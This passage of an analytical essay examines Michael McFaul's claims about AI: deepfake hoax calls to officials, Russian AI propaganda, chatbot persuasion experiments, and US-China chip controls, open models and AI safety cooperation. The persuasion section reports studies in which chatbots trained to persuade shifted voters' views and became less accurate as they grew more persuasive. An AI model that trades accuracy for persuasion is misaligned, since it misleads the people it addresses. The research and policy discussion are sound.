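Hoax calls to powerful people are older than deepfakes. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Playing Telephone* (2024) catalogued such calls to national leaders and found that Vovan and Lexus had made most of them, beginning in 2014. Their victims include Boris Johnson and Justin Trudeau. The pair got a show on the Kremlin-controlled channel NTV in 2016, according to Res Publica, which regards their calls as part of the Kremlin's influence operations rather than independent pranks. They still use the old methods, as when Stolyarov wore a fake moustache and called himself "Adolf" on a video call with Reza Pahlavi, the exiled son of Iran's last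 shah.

This trick works best on people who don't know the person being imitated, but AI could remove that main limit. Deividas Matulonis, an adviser to Lithuania's president, knew the Ukrainian official Rustem Umerov but was still almost certain he was speaking to him when Vovan and Lexus called. razomua.media's *AI Voiced Umerov, and an Advisor Believed It* reports that Matulonis thought they had reproduced the voice with AI. This is again the impression of a victim, who has the same motive to credit the technology.

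Other cases have no known link to the pair. In 2024 US Senator Ben Cardin joined a video call with a fake Kuleba, who asked about the coming election and whether Cardin supported firing long-range missiles into Russia. State Department officials told Cardin it was a deepfake, according to GZERO Media's *Ben Cardin’s deepfake debacle*, but it was not clear who had made it. Progreso Weekly's *Marco Rubio impersonator contacted officials using AI voice deepfakes* describes how someone used an AI-made voice to pose as the US secretary of state. It also reports that the engineering firm Arup told Hong Kong police in January 2024 that criminals using fake voices had cheated it out of $25 million.

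The questions, rather than the picture, made both Yermak and Cardin suspicious. Ben Wallace, then Britain's defence secretary, likewise ended a 2022 call with a fake Ukrainian prime minister after several misleading questions. Noticing odd questions can still help when better software improves the picture, but it is a fragile defence because a patient caller could ask nothing odd until the third conversation.

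Yermak's next step, checking with McFaul directly, was better because it works however good the fake is, as long as the person checking uses a number they already have. McFaul has said, half-joking, that his Ukrainian contacts now confirm it is him before they talk.

The evidence best supports McFaul's alarm here, because attempts are common and an impostor needs only one careless official. It does not support the word "new", since the same two men had been fooling politicians for eight years. A government that treats this as an AI problem may spend money on detection software when it should first require officials to call back to confirm a caller's identity.

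### Deceiving voters

The case for alarm about mass deception is weaker. In Stanford Engineering's *The future of AI and democracy*, Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily said of the 2024 elections that there had been millions of examples of AI-made media around the world, but "we didn't see many that had any impact." Most of the fakes never reached a large audience. Persily was giving an expert judgement rather than a measurement, and he spoke before the US midterms of November 2026, by which time the tools were much better.

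The war in Ukraine is a harder test, because Russia had strong reasons to try AI-made deception. In March 2022 hackers posted a deepfake on a Ukrainian news site in which President Volodymyr Zelenskyy appeared to tell his soldiers to surrender. It was so crude that even pro-Kremlin channels called it a fake. DFRLab's *AI tools usage for disinformation in the war in Ukraine*, which covers the war up to April 2024, found that later fakes were better but still had not fooled a broad audience. Presenting real footage in a false context was just as easy, and AI did not outperform such older methods. After the March 2024 attack on a Moscow concert hall, the Russian channel NTV aired a video in which a Ukrainian security official appeared to gloat about the attack. The video was made from two old interviews and an AI-generated voice. It reached many people because a national television channel broadcast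 it, and a forgery made without AI would have reached them the same way.

AI has made a clearer difference to the routine work of propaganda. In one operation on TikTok, thousands of videos in seven languages accused Ukraine's leaders of corruption, and AI narration hid the makers' accents. Russian translations, whose grammar Ukrainians used to mock, also improved. Producing natural-sounding English, a skill McFaul and Kass had expected to matter, is now easy for any country.

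Ukrainian News Agency reported in *Fake Kuleba calls US senator and asks about long-range weapons* that Russia made more AI content about the 2024 US presidential election than any other foreign country did. But that measures Russia's effort, not its influence, and Persily argues that such effort achieved little.

Persily's view of AI, which should not be read as McFaul's, extends beyond deepfakes. He thinks AI helps everyone in politics, good and bad, pursue the goals they already had, and he notes that platforms use it to find and remove bad actors. The clearest social harm he saw in the first years of generative AI was the surge in child sexual abuse images made with open models, which anyone can download and adapt. Open models keep a few companies from controlling the technology, but they also make it much harder to regulate.

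### Persuading voters

A chatbot can change a voter's mind without faking anything, and the experimental evidence for this is much stronger. Two large studies appeared in December 2025. For the one in Nature, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues randomly assigned about 2,300 Americans, before the 2024 election, to talk with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale. The pro-Trump one moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards Trump. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, opposing voters shifted by about 10 points.

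Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, writing in Science, tested how persuasive 19 models were with nearly 77,000 people in Britain, across 707 political issues. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and good instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual mattered much less. The best-performing set-up moved people by about 16 points on average. The models persuaded mostly by supplying a lot of information, and the methods that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate.

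These are large effects for politics. Exposure to Russian posts on Twitter in 2016 had no measurable effect on opinions, and having a conversation is clearly different from scrolling past a post. But the participants had agreed to talk with a chatbot about politics. A foreign government would have to get voters to start such a conversation or tamper with a chatbot they already use. Voters outside an experiment also hear from the other side, and a shift on a 100-point scale does not necessarily change how someone votes. The studies justify concern about what chatbots can do, but they are not evidence that chatbots have decided an election.

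### Dismissing true recordings as fake

Persily thinks the deeper problem is that politicians can now call real recordings fake. In August 2024, for example, Trump falsely claimed that AI had created the crowd in a photograph of a Harris rally. Persily worries that general suspicion makes lying easier and drives people back to the few sources their own side trusts. McFaul and Kass made a similar point in 2019.

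The best experimental evidence supports only part of this worry. In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno showed more than 15,000 Americans reports of real political scandals, along with invented responses from the politicians. Claiming the scandal was fake won back some support when the report was written, but mostly failed when there was video. It also did not lower trust in the media generally. The video result is reassuring for now, but it depends on people continuing to believe what they see, and convincing AI video has become much more common since those experiments.

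Carelessly calling something a deepfake can add to the doubt even when nobody is lying. Volkov disowned a real picture of himself, and three parliamentary committee chairmen from the Baltic states then warned the public about a deepfake that was probably a man in makeup. McFaul had better grounds for his warning, and he was right to tell people quickly that the caller was an impostor, but he could have done so without saying how the trick worked.

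## How does McFaul think the United States should compete with China in AI?

McFaul's fullest statement on AI seems to be a few paragraphs in *Autocrats vs. Democrats*, a 544-page book on great-power politics published in October 2025. He reposted them on 18 November 2026, as Donald Trump travelled to China, under the title *How To Manage Tech Competition with China* (McFaul, 2026). In them he looks for a "Goldilocks solution" between containing China completely and cooperating with it completely.

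### How far the rivalry resembles the Cold War

In the book, McFaul argues that power, regime type and leaders all now push the United States and China apart, because China has become stronger and more autocratic under a leader with global ambitions. Much of this looks like the Cold War, when two states with opposed ideologies also dominated the world and competed across it. He expects the rivalry to last for decades.

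He thinks the differences matter just as much. In an article for the Hoover Institution he lists six, two of which shape his views on technology: the American and Chinese economies are tightly connected, and countries such as India, Brazil and Saudi Arabia do not belong firmly to either camp.

McFaul also warns against overestimating China. In Stanford CDDRL's *Five Lessons on How the World's Great Powers Compete, and Why*, he says Americans underrated it for too long, but "now we've overshot". He remembers reading reports from the 1960s and 1970s that predicted the Soviet economy would overtake America's. He rejects the common description of China as an existential threat. In UCLA's *Autocrats vs. Democrats*, a spring 2026 talk about the book, he said he did not see China as intending to destroy the United States or able to do so.

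The Soviet forecasts are a limited guide, because China is already a far stronger economic competitor than the Soviet Union ever was. McFaul accepts this. An unofficial summary of his book on Pedro Doria's wiki, *Autocrats vs. Democrats, by Michael McFaul*, lists AI among the fields in which he thinks China is catching up. In *Reflections on Writing Autocrats vs. Democrats*, he admits he is uncertain about China's future power. He is also much less confident in his understanding of Xi Jinping's thinking than of Putin's, because he does not read Mandarin.

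McFaul also argues that China exports its ideology less ambitiously than the Soviet Union did, which he called one of his book's most controversial claims at UCLA. He thinks Xi mainly promotes a model of economic growth under authoritarian rule. AI complicates this claim because Chinese companies also sell surveillance cameras, facial recognition and censorship tools, which can help a government control its citizens whether or not its officials admire Xi. McFaul could therefore be right about ideology and still underestimate how much Chinese technology helps dictators. The paragraphs he reposted deal with a narrower danger, the Chinese government's collection of data on Americans and their allies, and he praises the Biden administration for stopping internet-connected cars from sending data to China.

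### Why McFaul opposes a complete break

Selective decoupling means cutting ties with China where American security or core economic interests are at stake, and keeping or even expanding them elsewhere. McFaul first argues against cutting all ties, saying a sharp break would cost American companies more than $1 trillion in sales over ten years. That is about $100 billion a year, or a third of one percent of the roughly $30 trillion US economy, and companies can often find other customers to replace lost sales. Anyone who thinks trade is helping China prepare for war would need more than this number to change their mind.

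McFaul's better argument is that a break with China would fail. Even during the Cold War, Europeans bought Soviet gas over American objections. After 2022, the democracies could not isolate Russia, whose economy is much smaller than China's. If Chinese companies offer poorer countries cheaper electric cars or AI models, those countries will ignore lectures from Washington about communism, especially if Washington has nothing to offer instead. A failed attempt would make the United States look weak while everyone else kept trading with China.

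McFaul adds that trade gives Xi something to lose if he invades Taiwan. China imports vast amounts of fuel by sea, which an enemy navy could block in wartime, and its factories need foreign components. McFaul says that trade makes war more expensive, but does not claim that it guarantees peace.

His own experience counts against the argument. In the Hoover Institution's *Axis, Rivalry, or Chaos* (2025), a podcast recorded that June, he recalled that the Obama administration had wanted Putin to "have more to lose" the next time he considered an invasion. It therefore supported a joint venture between ExxonMobil and the Russian state oil company Rosneft that the companies described as worth $500 billion. Putin invaded Ukraine anyway, and McFaul now calls the argument "flawed". He could reply that China depends more on trade than Russia did, and that Xi has taken fewer military risks than Putin.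 But the argument would then depend on how Xi weighs potential losses, and McFaul trusts his own judgment least on that subject.

McFaul also makes an uneven comparison when he says the United States depends less on China than China depends on the whole world. China would feel the full effect of that dependence only if the whole world stopped trading with it, and McFaul doubts that Washington could persuade other countries to join effective sanctions. His point about fuel is stronger, because a naval blockade would not need their agreement. Chip controls may even weaken the deterrent slightly, because Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips and China has less reason to keep Taiwan's factories running if it can't buy their best products.

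### What McFaul would cut and what he would keep

McFaul wants to completely stop Chinese exports of fentanyl ingredients to Mexico, the admission of Chinese military and intelligence officers to American universities, and the sale of the most sophisticated AI chips to China. He calls ending the chip sales "a worthy objective", but accepts that the controls have led Beijing to spend more on its own chip industry and to restrict trade in return. He would also end any technology transfer, investment or research collaboration that helps modernise the Chinese or Russian armed forces.

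But McFaul also thinks AI is "best served by some interaction between American and Chinese researchers". He does not explain how to reconcile this with his rule that American companies must not assist Chinese breakthroughs in AI, "especially" but not only military ones. Researchers publish methods that anyone can use. A Chinese engineer who learns from an American colleague how to train a model more cheaply has received help with AI, and nobody can tell in advance whether the army will benefit.

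The difficulty is greater with open models. McFaul wants the government to give American companies room to develop them, because he sees no other way to compete with Chinese AI companies around the world. Otherwise, a ministry in Kenya or Indonesia that wants a cheap model to run on its own computers will choose a Chinese one. But he also wants this done without helping the Chinese military choose targets or helping DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, develop its models. An open model that Kenya can download is also available to DeepSeek. In 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted Llama, an open model from Meta, for military use. The United States could hold back its most capable models and release weaker ones, but those would compete less well. McFaul does not say which he would choose.

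He also wants the "free world" to cooperate more on AI safety, building on a meeting of government AI safety institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. These institutes test advanced models for dangerous abilities and study how to make them safer. According to the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Celebrates the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), delegates came from eight countries and the European Union, and they pledged $11 million for research on guarding against fraud and non-consensual deepfakes. The countries did not include China, but the network still doesn't fit neatly into a division between autocrats and democrats, because it includes Singapore and Kenya, which Freedom House, whose ratings McFaul uses, classes as only partly free.

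The American part of the plan has since weakened. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* describes an administration that has rolled back its own AI governance and attacked other countries and organisations that try to coordinate theirs. China has set up a counterpart to the Western institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces to a small group of Chinese scientists who began to worry about AI safety in the late 2010s. If a network of free countries left this body out, the network would have no influence on how one of the two leading AI powers tests its models.

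RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) cites American cooperation with the Soviet Union on permissive action links, which prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon, as a precedent for helping a rival with safety. The United States was safer if Soviet weapons had these devices too. RAND warns that help with AI safety must not also help China advance its AI. This is harder than with permissive action links, which do not make a weapon more powerful. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful, including to an army.

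McFaul does not seem to have discussed the possibility that humans could lose control of AI. He comes closest in Stanford CDDRL's *Meet Our Researchers*, where he lists "nonproliferation of dangerous technologies like AI and bioweapons" among the existential issues on which the United States should work with China and Russia. Nonproliferation means limiting who has a technology, which conflicts with releasing open models for anyone to use. He could support both only by saying which models are too dangerous to release, and he has not done so.

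### One chip sale

Nvidia's H200 AI chip is a useful test of McFaul's policy. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. Rules that followed in January 2026 barred the buyers from using the chips for military purposes.

McFaul would restrict "the most sophisticated chips", but whether Nvidia's H200 is one of them depends on the measure. The Biden administration scored chips by multiplying their speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the numbers they work on. It required a licence for any chip that scored 4,800 or more, and would normally refuse one for China. The H200 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a score of about 15,840, more than three times the limit. By December 2025, however, Nvidia was already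 selling a newer and faster generation, which made the H200 out of date by comparison. McFaul praises what the Biden administration began, which suggests that he would not allow the H200 to be sold to China, but he gives no threshold of his own.

McFaul would stop any technology transfer that helps the Chinese military, but it is hard to tell which AI chip sales would do so. A Chinese shopping company with no military contracts could rent its chips to a company that has them, or train a model that the army later uses. Nvidia can't see what a chip in a Chinese data centre is calculating, so a buyer's promise is hard to check. McFaul's rule would block almost every AI chip sale if any possible military use counted, but almost none if the use had to be proven.

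The effect on China's industry is also unclear. A refusal gives Chinese companies a reason to buy from Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, and every order helps Huawei improve. A sale might keep them dependent on Nvidia. But when Washington allowed the sale of some of Nvidia's weaker chips in 2025, Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying them. That suggests Beijing wants its own industry whatever Washington decides, so the United States would gain less from selling than Nvidia's supporters hope.

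In the foreword to Bateman's *U.S.-China Technological "Decoupling"*, a 2022 Carnegie report, the writer also supports a partial separation but calls the idea "pretty vague" and asks whether it means cutting 15 percent of technological ties or 85. McFaul's answer lies somewhere in between, which is too imprecise to help an official decide on a licence application.

McFaul linked his November 2026 post to what he called the "Jensen Huang/Nvidia scandal" (Huang is Nvidia's chief executive), but he did not say what the affair meant for his policy. He invited readers' comments because he was preparing to revise the book for paperback. A revision would have to address a change in politics. The paragraphs he reposted argue mostly against people close to Trump who want to cut too many ties. By 2026, however, McFaul was telling his UCLA audience that Trump wanted to be friends with Xi, and a president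 who sells advanced chips to China is making the opposite mistake.

### Running faster

McFaul would rather improve American technology than obstruct China's. He said in October 2025, in *Michael McFaul on his book “Autocrats Vs. Democrats”* (Kim, 2025), that the United States had to "run faster at home instead of just focusing on tripping up the Chinese." He wanted the country to spend more on research and be more welcoming to foreign students, pointing out that immigrants had founded and ran some of Silicon Valley's most successful companies. He criticised the Trump administration for withdrawing research money, deterring foreign students and alienating allies with tariffs.

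These proposals make sense whether China is weaker or stronger than McFaul thinks. Allies also matter to the chip controls, because Dutch and Japanese companies make much of the machinery that chip factories need. If their governments let China buy it, American restrictions achieve much less.

McFaul's overall view of China has changed less than the details. In the December 2019 Sinica Podcast episode *Former U.S. Ambassador Michael McFaul*, he discussed why US policy toward China needed to be very different from its policy toward Russia, and he still thinks so. In the 2025 interview, he regretted how the United States had brought China into the World Trade Organization, because he thought Washington had moved too fast, enforced the rules too weakly and underestimated the damage to American industry. He called the West's dependence on China for rare earths, metals that weapons and electronics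 need, "just bad policy". His remedy is to buy from more countries, especially allies, while still trading with China.

### More separation, or a bargain?

Supporters of a fuller break can use that admission against him. Robert Lighthizer, the US trade representative in Trump's first term, has long argued that America's trade deficit enriches a dangerous rival. In 2025 China restricted its exports of rare earths, and American manufacturers soon faced shortages. On this view, interdependence restrains Washington at least as much as Beijing. McFaul replies that the United States should diversify its supply. That is sensible but slow, because new mines and refineries take years to build. Diversifying still costs less than ending the large share of trade unrelated to weapons or AI.

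Other critics, including Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations, think the controls McFaul supports do not work. Mallaby favours a bargain with Beijing instead. Early reports of success may be unreliable. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), an article on the lessons of Western export controls in the Cold War, notes that commentators called the first Trump administration's sanctions on Huawei a "lethal blow". Huawei recovered and became Nvidia's main Chinese competitor. The article also cites reports that later controls caused equipment shortages and left Chinese chipmakers with few usable chips.

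Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy in Biden's National Security Council, thinks the controls are working. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* he argues that Huawei cannot catch up with Nvidia and dismisses Huang's remark that China is "nanoseconds behind". In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Are We Ready* he calls advanced chips "the single hardest thing in the world to make", so he expects China to find them harder to copy than its earlier industrial successes.

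McGuire and the critics are partly measuring different things. Chinese companies can build good models even if controls leave them with far fewer good chips, because they can use their chips more efficiently or learn from American models. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that three US security agencies had accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of "industrial-scale" distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. McFaul says he does not want to help DeepSeek, but his chip policy cannot prevent distillation. American companies would have to spot and block the accounts involved, and that would not work for open models, which people can use without an account.

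Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects Beijing to reject any agreement to slow AI development that leaves China permanently in second place, and would threaten to restrict trade unless China accepts limits that bind both countries. This gives McFaul another reason to keep trading, because the United States can't threaten to cut ties it has already cut. But McFaul would probably object to linking trade to AI limits. At UCLA he said that for cooperation with a rival to work, "you can't link these things together". His examples were joint work with the Soviet Union on smallpox, space and the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, which the two countries signed during the Vietnam War.

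Those examples are encouraging, but agreeing on AI would be harder. Neither government expected to gain from smallpox, and both already had nuclear weapons when they agreed to keep them from others. An agreement to slow AI would restrain the two leading countries in a technology that each hopes will make it richer and stronger. China is therefore likely to see chip controls as an attempt to hold it back, which makes trade and safety hard to separate. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* goes further and blames aggressive American policy for disrupting progress towards a global framework for AI safety.

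Washington and Beijing had planned an official dialogue on AI for September 2026. Before those talks, the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged them to agree on how to define urgent safety concerns and to consider sharing research. That would suit McFaul's approach, since the two countries could discuss a shared danger without giving up the competition.

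### One race, or several?

McFaul treats technology as one part of the US-China rivalry, alongside armies, alliances and ideas. He gives it less weight than Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, who calls it "the central front" in *The Tech High Ground* (2026). McFaul does describe great-power competition as a race, in which the United States leads and China is catching up.

Colin Kahl, McFaul's successor at FSI, argues that the AI race has no single winner. One country might build the most capable models while the other puts AI into more factories or supplies more of the world's software. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin says that a model's size and openness affect who uses it and on what devices. The idea of several contests fits McFaul's interest in open models and poorer countries better than his image of a single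 race. It also makes selective decoupling harder to apply, because a sale could help China in one contest while keeping it dependent in another.

Reviewers have disagreed about the book's division of the world into autocracies and democracies. Kirkus Reviews praised *Autocrats vs. Democrats* for its wealth of facts, and CEPA's review, *Can Democracies Prevail*, welcomed its dozens of recommendations. The American Conservative's review, *Propaganda Reset*, accused McFaul of advancing "liberal imperialism" under the guise of defending democracies. The foreign-policy scholar Emma Ashford reviewed the book for Reason under the title *A Nostalgic Read for Foreign Policy Elites*.

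The charge of imperialism fits McFaul's China policy poorly, since he opposes treating China as an existential enemy and wants to keep most trade. The charge of nostalgia is harder to dismiss, because American technology policy no longer depends on whether a country is a democracy or an autocracy. In November 2025 the US government approved sales of Nvidia's most advanced chips to state-backed companies in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, both autocracies. Officials could have used McFaul's test of whether a sale helps the Chinese military to make that decision, but not the division between autocracies and democracies in his book's title.
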